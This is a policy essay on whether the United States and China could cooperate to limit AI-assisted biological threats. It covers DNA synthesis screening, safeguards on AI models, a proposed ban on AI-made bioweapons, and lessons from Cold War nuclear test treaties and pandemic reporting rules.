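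### How a supplier checks an order

Biologists routinely order custom DNA and RNA online from companies that synthesise it. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, before shipping. *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* (Wang, Sun and Zhang, 2025), a review from Tianjin University, describes three steps. The supplier's software compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and what the order is for, using evidence such as published research or a business licence. If they still have doubts, they hold the order and report it to the authorities. Many matches are harmless genes, and reviewing them by hand adds to the cost.

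People who worry about AI favor DNA synthesis screening because someone still has to make any sequence a model helps design. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a law that requires screening. Leaders of American synthetic DNA companies also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

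DNA suppliers have asked for regulation, which is unusual for an industry, because careful suppliers lose business to careless ones. Gammack, an executive of a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, and that a rival who skips it may win the order. The cost to society looks modest. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent, though any such figure depends heavily on how likely the analyst thinks an attack is.

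Firms with roughly 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity already screen orders voluntarily, according to a ChinaTalk article that proposes screening as a subject for the US-China talks. But a customer they refuse can try a supplier that does not screen. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, so an American law alone would leave many suppliers free to skip screening, and a pathogen made with their help could still reach the United States.

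China's share of sales is much smaller. Zhang (2025), in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, puts the Chinese market at 0.9 billion yuan out of 7.16 billion worldwide in 2023, or about 13%. If the two figures count the same sort of company, Chinese suppliers are smaller than average. That would make the gap worse than it appears from sales alone, because a small firm with thin margins has more reason to skip a check its customers haven't asked for.

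### American rules since November 2026

The United States has had screening guidance since 2010. In April 2024, the Biden administration told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework in May 2025, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement took so long that suppliers did not know what would be required of them. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the promised guidance had still not appeared in early October 2026, when suppliers were days away from a stage of the old standard that required them to catch sequences by what they do as well as what they resemble.

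The White House finally issued its new policy on 5 November, 15 months after its own deadline. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the details. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The same goes for benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. To be certified, a supplier has to:

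- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, except for limited offline use. Offenders can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

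This improves on a system in which suppliers vouched for themselves. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so it is unlikely to apply to a terrorist's order. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to start. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further doubts from American scientists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from anyone. Drew Endy welcomes the policy but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to carry it out.

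Congress could close the largest gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Companies that broke them could face penalties of up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). A House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). By mid-November neither bill had become law, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative was urging Congress to merge them and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

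### Chinese rules, and whose list it is

China has no national rule that requires suppliers to screen, but its Biosecurity Law could support one. The law makes organisations responsible for the safety of their own biotechnology work. It also requires buyers of listed equipment and biological agents to register their purchases so that officials can trace them, according to Mondaq's *我国生物安全及人类遗传资源监管合规要点综述（2026版）* (2026). Regulators could presumably add DNA synthesisers to such a list without a new law. Two large suppliers with Chinese links, BGI and GenScript, belong to an international industry group whose members promise to screen.

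In a survey that ended in March 2025, Zhang found that Chinese companies in the industry used different software and standards, and that some updated their databases only once a year. The companies relied too much on the customer's identity when deciding whether to fill orders, and applied lower standards to orders from within China than to those from abroad. They also worried about the cost of a mandate.

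*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American market-access rules could spread screening around the world, because foreign suppliers would adopt it to keep American customers. That may well work for Chinese exports without any need for diplomacy. It would do much less about orders placed within China with Chinese suppliers, where Zhang found the weaker checks, so Beijing would still need a rule of its own.

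Wang and colleagues want China to have its own screening platform. They object mainly to the American export controls built into the widely used platforms. Under the 2023 and 2024 American guidance, a supplier checks foreign orders against the US list of controlled goods, and checks customers against the US list of restricted people and organisations. A Chinese laboratory could therefore fail a biosecurity check because the United States had sanctioned it for an unrelated reason. They also note that it is unclear whether order data count as "important data", which companies can't send abroad without a security assessment.

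This complaint is reasonable, but negotiators could mostly address it. The two governments could agree on which sequences suppliers should check while each decided for itself which customers to trust. Instead of an American document, they could start from the standard for synthetic genes that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, although Wang and colleagues note that countries have yet to agree on how to apply it to screening.

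### Safeguards on models

Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and some add filters that detect and block dangerous answers. Anthropic's filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026). Developers without filters save that money, so AI companies face a milder version of the DNA suppliers' problem. ChinaTalk's article reports that leading Chinese models are about as capable as Western ones on tests of dual-use biology but have much less effective safeguards, so Chinese developers would have more work to do to meet a common rule.

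Both countries could also adopt access controls, under which a company limits specialised biological tools, or the strongest biological abilities of a general model, to scientists it has vetted. Legitimate research could continue, but the countries would again have to decide whose list to use. The US Commerce Department has already barred foreign nationals from one Anthropic model. An American vetting office would probably not approve a virologist in Wuhan, so each country would have to vet its own scientists.

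Neither method is reliable for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. The main remaining control is the decision whether to publish the weights, and limits on publication would mostly affect Chinese developers.

### A ban on AI-made biological weapons

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the first international agreements on AI should be narrow, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*, reports that Amodei named bioterrorism as one of the two main risks, alongside models that their developers can't control. Earlier that month, he had said he hoped Trump and Xi would agree on such a ban when they met, but thought a "speed limit" on AI progress would be very difficult because of military incentives, according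 to press coverage quoted in the blog post *Silly* (2026). Neither government's account of the Washington summit mentioned a ban.

The United States and China have already accepted most of one biological limit. Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, whose first article forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". The third article forbids them to help anyone else do so. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) explains that member states have repeatedly confirmed that the first article covers new science. A government that used AI to make a biological weapon would therefore be breaking the treaty.

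A new ban could still add to the Convention by spelling out duties that it leaves vague. The Convention's restrictions depend on an activity's purpose, so they barely address a company that releases a general-purpose model for good reasons but without adequate safeguards. A ban could require governments to prevent such releases. Alexanian and colleagues make a similar argument about DNA. They think the Convention already obliges states to adopt control measures and that screening is a suitable one, and they want member states to recognise this explicitly.

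Without such duties, a ban would mostly repeat the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. A joint statement by Trump and Xi might still have some political value. Fluegel (2025) recounts in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention. He could therefore present the statement as his own idea.

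### Lewis's objection

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) calls proposals like Amodei's "disconnected from reality". He argues that countries reach agreements of this kind only when they see the same threat and agree that they must act. The Cuban Missile Crisis had that effect for nuclear weapons, but China seems to believe it can manage the risks of AI without pausing development. Lewis also thinks that every additional participant makes agreement harder, so the UN is a poor place to begin.

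He suspects that China might join talks in order to slow the United States down. He writes that in past talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Biology makes the problem harder, since breweries and weapons plants use some of the same equipment. He also doubts that AI changes much, because biological weapons are still unpredictable and can still infect the people who use them.

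Lewis wrote on 31 August that China appeared unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously, but within a month the two governments had announced a regular dialogue, although it commits them only to exchanging views. His point about infection is a good reason for a state to avoid these weapons, but a weaker one for a terrorist who doesn't expect to survive. His remark about thresholds is harder to answer, because each government would have an incentive to propose a capability threshold that mainly covered the other's models, and would expect the other to do the same.

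ChinaTalk's article responds to this kind of objection by distinguishing "contingent" cooperation, which works only if both sides act together, from "demonstrated" cooperation, in which each side does something it wants to do anyway and lets the other see it. Arms control is contingent because a country that disarms while its rival cheats ends up weaker. But a government that requires its DNA suppliers to screen orders is somewhat safer whatever the other government does. The burden falls on those companies, so neither country has to slow its AI.

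This seems right, but it addresses a different worry from Lewis's. Screening is aimed at individuals and small groups who have to buy their DNA. A state that wanted a biological weapon could make its own DNA or tell a supplier to approve the order. A screening agreement therefore avoids the problem of trusting a rival government by not covering that government's own conduct.

### Where a shared threshold is needed

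The minimum sequence length for screening was 200 nucleotides in the American guidance of 2010 and is 50 in the new policy, while Chinese companies' minimums vary between the two. These are technical settings, and the two countries could choose different ones and both still benefit. They could also share targets for results. The funder Sentinel Bio, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through, so the governments would have to exchange the detailed results in private. They could do all this without agreeing on how dangerous any AI model is.

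A ban on using AI to make biological weapons is a red line and needs no numerical threshold. Negotiators would still have to define which uses it covers, because vaccine researchers use the same AI tools that could help make a weapon.

Safeguards on models do need a threshold. Every public model could refuse the most plainly dangerous requests, but filters, vetting and limits on open release cost money and hinder scientists, so governments would want to reserve them for models above some level of capability. Public TV reported in June 2026 that Amodei had proposed a compute threshold above which models must undergo independent testing for biological and other risks, with the government able to block a release. Each country could apply such a rule separately to closed models. For open-weight models, the looser of the two thresholds would in effect apply to both countries, because anyone could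 download whatever it allowed. The two governments would have to negotiate that threshold, but they could require screening domestically long before they finished.

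## What does the record of arms control show?

The closest precedent for a shared AI threshold is a limit on nuclear tests. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground weapon tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. They settled on the number within a few months. The treaty took 16 years to enter into force, largely because the two governments couldn't agree on how to measure a test's yield.

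### A number both sides could accept

Negotiators tried for a complete nuclear test ban in 1958. They failed because the Soviet Union would not accept the verification that the United States and Britain wanted, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

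The 1974 threshold ended tests of the largest warheads, which both countries had carried out many times in the 1960s. But it left them free to develop new weapons below the line, and they did, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, points out. The limit was acceptable partly because each side gave up fairly little. An AI threshold that Washington and Beijing could sign within months would probably have the same weakness.

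The treaty confined tests to designated sites. It also required each government to share data on the geology of its sites and the yields of some tests, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. Bomb designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Either side could still ask for consultations about them.

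Peaceful explosions were a possible loophole, because Soviet engineers also used nuclear devices for civilian projects. The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* explains that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of peaceful nuclear devices and weapons. A companion treaty in 1976 therefore applied the same 150-kiloton limit to individual peaceful explosions, so that the size of an explosion mattered and nobody had to prove its purpose.

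### Measuring an explosion from another continent

American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves. They converted the ground motion at distant stations into a magnitude, then used a formula that the Office of Technology Assessment gives in this general form:

M = A + B log Y + bias correction

M is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A and B are constants that seismologists work out from explosions of known yield. The Americans mostly used their own tests in Nevada, where the rock deep underground is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the energy well. A Soviet test therefore registered a higher magnitude at a distance than an American test of the same yield. The bias correction was supposed to remove this difference.

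Formulas for both sites appear in a later paper by Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*:

- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y
- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + (0.75 × 2.176), or 6.082. An analyst who puts 6.082 into the Nevada formula gets a logarithm of (6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.669. That corresponds to 467 kilotons, so a legal test appears to be about three times the limit.

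To correct for this, the analyst subtracts something from the magnitude before using the Nevada formula. The estimate depends heavily on how much.

| Amount subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield of the same 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 467 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

Evernden and Marsh (1987) write in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* that the US government chose 0.20 in 1977, although the evidence at the time pointed to at least 0.40. They blame this choice for the accusations of cheating that followed.

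### Were the Soviets cheating?

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. One main argument was that several had produced much larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. The other was that the largest tests at Semipalatinsk had grown markedly about two years after the signing, as if the Soviets had begun at the limit and then gone past it.

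The Office of Technology Assessment found neither argument convincing. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, but so did roughly the same number of American tests when analysts applied the same method. If a country tests at exactly the limit, about half the measurements will come out slightly above it. The growth at Semipalatinsk might have happened because the Soviets moved their larger tests there from an Arctic site. The Soviets had also offered to let Americans calibrate Semipalatinsk. A cheater would have had good reason not to make that offer, because calibration improves the estimates of past tests as well as future ones.

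Seismic waves that travel along the surface also offered a way around the geological problem, because they largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared yields estimated from these waves with those from the uncorrected Nevada formula, and found that the formula's estimates were three to four times too high. Even with a correction of 0.45, the largest Soviet tests after 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons, which could have been a small excess over the limit or a small error in the formula. The Soviet Union was probably keeping to the limit, but the seismic data of the time couldn't rule out minor breaches.

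Officials often described seismic estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that for a reading of 150 kilotons, the true yield would lie between 75 and 300 kilotons 95% of the time. But much of that error was random, so a country couldn't rely on it to hide illegal tests. If each illegal test had an even chance of looking legal, five of them would all look legal only about 3% of the time. The geological bias was a more serious problem because it pushed every estimate in the same direction, so more tests would not have averaged it out.

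### Two explosions in 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union were to exchange calibration data only after ratifying the treaty, but the US Senate would not consent to ratification, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. From 1976 each government instead declared that it would observe the limit. Many experts doubted that the exchange would have helped much, because the original treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

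They resolved this by measuring two explosions together. Under an agreement signed in Moscow in May 1988, each side took its equipment to the other's test site. The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk in September. The American method, called CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it. Scientists calculate the wave's speed from the rate of shortening, then use it to estimate the yield. The stated accuracy was a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 150 kilotons could mean a true yield of anywhere from about 115 to 195. The Office of Technology Assessment expected seismic measurements to be as accurate once someone had calibrated the site, and they would not require foreigners to attend every test.

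Analysing the radioactive by-products would have been even more accurate, to within about 10%, but it could have revealed details of the weapon's design. A cruder measurement that revealed less was therefore a better basis for a treaty.

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. People tend to say such things after a successful visit, and the visits were possible only because relations had improved under Mikhail Gorbachev. But the experiments did help settle the dispute. In June 1990 the governments agreed on new protocols providing for on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons and CORRTEX-type measurements above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on 11 December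 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so the new system was never used on a Soviet explosion.

### A ban without a measurement

The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, imposed a complete ban but provided no means of checking compliance. The Soviet Union helped to found the treaty in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme's existence was not acknowledged until 1992, by the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin.

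The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking treaties on biological weapons and nuclear testing. It was right about biological weapons and probably wrong about nuclear tests, but other governments would have struggled to tell that from the accusations. Independent seismologists could at least examine the data on nuclear tests, whereas the evidence on biological weapons came mainly from intelligence reports, defectors and an outbreak with a disputed cause.

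In 1995, negotiators began work on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and admit inspectors. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. Cai Cuihong's objection to foreign audits of Chinese model weights and training data is similar, so American negotiators would find it hard to dismiss.

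Compliance and verification are again under discussion. In August 2026, members of the Biological Weapons Convention held the second-to-last session of a four-year working group, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They made progress on plans for a body to review new science, but remained divided over when a country may refuse to export biological materials and technology. Five negotiating days remained to finish a report for the 2027 review conference.

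The working group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, had another frustrating meeting in Geneva in November, this time on autonomous weapons. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating a set of rules, but the conference agreed only to continue its discussions until 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. "Diplomats are very slow," Meyer said. The conference works by consensus, so any one country can block a result. This supports Lewis's view that the UN is a poor place to begin. A bilateral agreement could also fail, but only two governments would have to accept it.

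### The hotline and the navies

Some of the more useful Cold War agreements did not limit weapons. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the "hotline", which used teleprinters so that each side had a written text to translate and consider. During the 1967 war in the Middle East, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flight for an attack on Egypt.

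The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and some had collided. The two governments agreed that their crews would signal their intentions and would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met each year to review complaints. Serious incidents became less common, although better relations in the early 1970s probably helped too.

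Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, and the Americans refused. The agreement therefore had no numerical threshold, but it described dangerous behaviour in terms a ship's captain could recognise. This is encouraging for the planned AI incident channel. The two governments could start with a short list of examples of what to report and revise it every year.

### Washington's record with Beijing

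The United States and China already have a crisis line between their defence ministries. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, defence secretary Lloyd Austin tried to use the line to reach his counterpart. The Chinese military did not connect the call, and China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The problem was political, so better equipment would not have solved it. Kimmel thinks the same could happen in a politically sensitive AI incident. The two governments would therefore need to agree in advance that answering a call is not an admission of fault.

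Regular talks have been fragile too. China suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues, as well as talks on climate change, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. It had also pulled back from contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001. The American and Soviet navies mostly kept up their annual meetings through similar crises, perhaps partly because the meetings were dull, technical and run by people with a direct interest in avoiding collisions. An AI channel run by engineers might last longer than one that depends on how well the presidents get along.

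The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft depended on intent, so an accuser had to show both who took a file and why. Applying the 150-kiloton limit required no proof of motive. An AI agreement against "malicious use", a phrase Xi used in a speech in July 2026, could repeat the mistake of depending on intent. Kimmel warns that even "secure and controllable" can mean protecting either users or a country's own technology industry.

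China has also been unwilling to accept nuclear limits while it is behind. By outside estimates, it had about 600 warheads in 2025, while the United States and Russia each had several thousand. Kimmel believes China is racing for parity instead of negotiating, and considers this a better parallel for AI than the Cold War treaties. If the parallel holds, Beijing would probably see a cap on frontier models as a way to preserve the American lead.

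This objection applies less to limits aimed at third parties. The Soviet Union still had the smaller arsenal in 1968, when it joined the United States in signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mainly restricted other countries. A limit on AI help for terrorists has some of the same appeal, though it would weigh more heavily on Chinese developers.

The current state of nuclear arms control won't help American negotiators persuade China to accept a binding limit on AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and required inspections and regular exchanges of data. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement, so the United States now has no binding limit on its own nuclear arsenal.

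### How much of this applies to AI

MacCarthy and Schonander call Cold War cooperation instructive, though "not completely analogous". They note that the superpowers worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. They see this as a precedent for the exchange of test methods they favour.

In 1988 each government owned the bomb, the test site and the laboratory that employed the scientists. But companies own most frontier AI models, so American officials can't offer one for a joint experiment unless its developer agrees or a law requires it to.

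An underground nuclear test slightly over the limit did little lasting harm, which is why the two governments could forgive one or two a year. Governments couldn't be as forgiving about the release of a dangerous open-weight model, because copying would make the mistake more harmful. The threshold for such models would therefore need a wide margin for error.

Dangerous AI is also much harder to detect than a large nuclear test, which seismometers on other continents can pick up even if the country wants to keep it secret. A model that becomes dangerous in a data centre produces no comparable signal, so verifying limits on AI looks more like verifying limits on biological weapons than verifying a ban on nuclear tests.

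Limits on AI would also need revising sooner than limits on nuclear tests did. The United States and the Soviet Union could spend 16 years on the 150-kiloton limit because a kiloton meant the same thing in 1990 as in 1974. Google DeepMind, by contrast, published four versions of its framework in two years. The Office of Technology Assessment recommended phasing in further limits on nuclear tests. The governments would begin with a threshold that existing methods could check with high confidence, such as 10 kilotons, build a monitoring network good enough to check a lower one, and reduce the limit as they gained experience. This seems a sensible model for AI. The United States and China could begin with a crude test for one danger and set dates for revising it, since they would have to revise it anyway.

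Calibration is the most useful part to copy. Evaluators in the two countries could give the same biology test to equally capable models and get different scores because one group prompted its model more skilfully or gave it better tools. Like the error caused by Nevada's geology, this one would be systematic, and each government might mistake it for dishonesty by the other. The two groups could measure the error by testing the same model and comparing results. This would be far easier than it was in 1988, because both could download an open-weight model without flying equipment to a desert or revealing a secret design. They could also do it before agreeing on any threshold. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union put off calibration until ratification and lost more than a decade.

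## What does the record of pandemic cooperation show?

Governments already share a threshold for reporting disease outbreaks. The *International Health Regulations (2005)* of the World Health Organization (WHO) set it. Almost every country accepted the regulations, including China and the United States, though the United States has since left WHO. Negotiators had spent about a decade revising an older set of regulations, and they finished quickly after SARS, a new and deadly coronavirus, spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003. Chinese officials had kept that outbreak quiet for months.

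### Four questions and a 24-hour clock

The regulations give each government four questions to ask about an outbreak on its territory. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment.

| Question | Grounds for answering yes |
|---|---|
| Is the impact on public health serious? | Unusually many cases or deaths; infected health workers; a need for outside help |
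| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An unknown agent; cases more severe than expected; the return of an eliminated disease |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Links to similar cases abroad; recent travel by a patient |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Restrictions after similar events in the past; questions from foreign officials or the international media |

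A government must report even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or any new subtype of human influenza, without first going through the questions. A list like this is quick to apply but covers only known dangers. The virus that causes COVID-19 is closely related to the SARS virus but was not on the list, so Chinese officials had to use the questions.

The questions mostly concern an event's consequences, and a government doesn't have to explain the cause. The duty to share information applies "irrespective of origin or source", so a country can report an outbreak before anyone knows whether it began in a market or a laboratory. Unlike the 2015 US-China pledge on commercial hacking, the rule doesn't depend on proving intent. A government that knows too little to answer the questions should still consult WHO, which will generally keep the information confidential at first.

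WHO can pick up reports from news articles and other sources without waiting for the government concerned, and then ask that government to confirm them. The government has 24 hours to send an initial reply.

The main weakness is that the 24 hours begin only when a government has assessed the event, and the article that creates the duty sets no deadline for the assessment. Another part of the regulations mentions assessing urgent reports within 48 hours, but only as an ability that countries should develop. After COVID-19, the United States, India and New Zealand proposed putting a 48-hour limit into the article itself, and Russia and Malaysia proposed similar wording, according to a compilation by WHO (2023). Governments left the limit out of the amendments they adopted in 2024.

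Officials may also need permission to report. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the office that deals with WHO seeks the health department's approval before it reports a confirmed case of a listed disease.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. The news reached WHO the next day by three routes, according to *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's report on an inquiry requested by WHO's members. None was a notification from the Chinese government. Taiwan's disease-control agency emailed WHO after seeing media reports, a disease-tracking website carried a translated news article, and WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan.

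By then the answer to at least two of the four questions appeared to be yes. The cause was unknown, health officials elsewhere were asking about the outbreak, and SARS had led to travel restrictions. If Chinese officials had taken 48 hours from 30 December to assess the outbreak and another 24 to report it to WHO, they would have reported it on 2 January. They briefed WHO on 3 January, after it had asked for information. By that count the first report was about a day late, which probably made little difference to the pandemic.

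The later delays were longer. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January, but no complete sequence became public until 11 January. Chinese experts publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, although the Panel found that there were signs by the end of December that this was likely. The regulations require a government to keep sending timely and detailed information after its first report. China did much worse on this duty than on the initial threshold.

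WHO has a separate threshold for declaring an international emergency. On 22 and 23 January, its expert committee split over whether to recommend a declaration, and WHO declared the emergency on 30 January. The Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, eight days earlier. The Panel also thought WHO could have told countries sooner to assume that a new respiratory virus was spreading between people unless the evidence showed otherwise.

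Most governments then did little until March, and the Panel called February "a lost month". WHO's declaration did not oblige them to act. The 2024 amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but WHO's recommendations to governments are still only advice.

Chinese officials directly warned Robert Redfield, the head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), about the new virus on 3 January, according to ChinaFile's *Is U.S.-China Cooperation on COVID-19 Still Possible?*. He was alarmed enough to inform the health secretary. This direct contact worked within days of the first notices, but the American government, like most others, still wasted February. A warning sent through an AI incident channel could also go unused if neither government had decided beforehand what to do with it.

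### What a government loses by reporting

Clearer criteria or a shorter deadline would have fixed some of these problems, but governments would still have had good reasons not to report outbreaks. An outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015 and cost the country $2.6 billion in lost tourism. Many outbreaks die out, so a government that waits may avoid such losses. The fourth question makes the problem worse, because the risk of foreign restrictions both helps to trigger the duty to report and makes reporting expensive.

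Individuals had reasons to stay quiet too. Officials accused a Wuhan doctor of spreading rumours after he raised the alarm, and he later died of the disease, according to *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020). The day after a Shanghai laboratory published the first genome of the virus, the authorities ordered it to close for "rectification". A threshold for governments does little good if the people who see the danger first are afraid to tell their own government.

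The Panel found that public health officials at every level "only see downsides" in drawing attention to an outbreak. It wanted WHO to have the power to publish information without a government's approval and to investigate at short notice. Under the amended regulations, WHO still has to consult the government before publishing information the government has reported, and can only offer to send experts.

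Lawrence Gostin, a health-law scholar at Georgetown University, thought the Panel's proposals would give WHO "no real power to enforce state compliance", according to PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts*. He also criticised the Panel for not holding China accountable for its delays, according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). The Panel's restraint is defensible because governments that expect public blame have another reason to hide the next outbreak. But if they also face no penalty for failing to report one, the system depends mostly on their goodwill.

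### American and Chinese disease control

The United States and China built some goodwill after SARS. They worked together on disease control and reached an agreement that called for timely information about outbreaks, according to China Focus (2020). Cooperation could be quick. When a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in eastern China in 2013, Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence on the day the government announced the first cases and sent samples abroad within weeks.

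In November 2017, Trump and Xi promised to "rapidly and continuously share influenza viruses with human pandemic potential", according to the White House (2017). But by August 2018, American officials and scientists were complaining that China had withheld H7N9 samples for more than a year despite repeated requests, which means the withholding began before the promise and continued after it. The published promise set no deadline for sharing and no remedy for delays. By 2018 the two countries were also fighting a trade war. The AI commitments of September 2026 are similarly vague and depend on the same sort of relationship.

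The United States also reduced its presence in China. Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* reported that the US CDC's staff there had fallen from about 47 to 14. Greenberg found that the CDC's programme for spotting new diseases had gone from four Americans to none. KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China's Disease Control Agency Left Post In July* reported that an American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease-control agency left in July 2019, shortly before the US government cut her post.

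The American government had several reasons. Money that Congress approved after the 2014 Ebola epidemic ran out in 2019, and a US official told Reuters that the White House saw the relationship as one-sided. The US Agency for International Development closed its Beijing office partly because it had lost access to Chinese officials.

Experts disagree about how much this mattered. Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, told Reuters the problem was Chinese censorship. Tom Frieden, a former head of the CDC, told Greenberg that more Americans in the office might have brought earlier information. More staff could hardly have sped up the first alert much, since it reached WHO within a day of the Wuhan notices. But an epidemiologist with trusted Chinese colleagues might have learned before 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, which was the information other countries most needed.

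### Why smallpox was different

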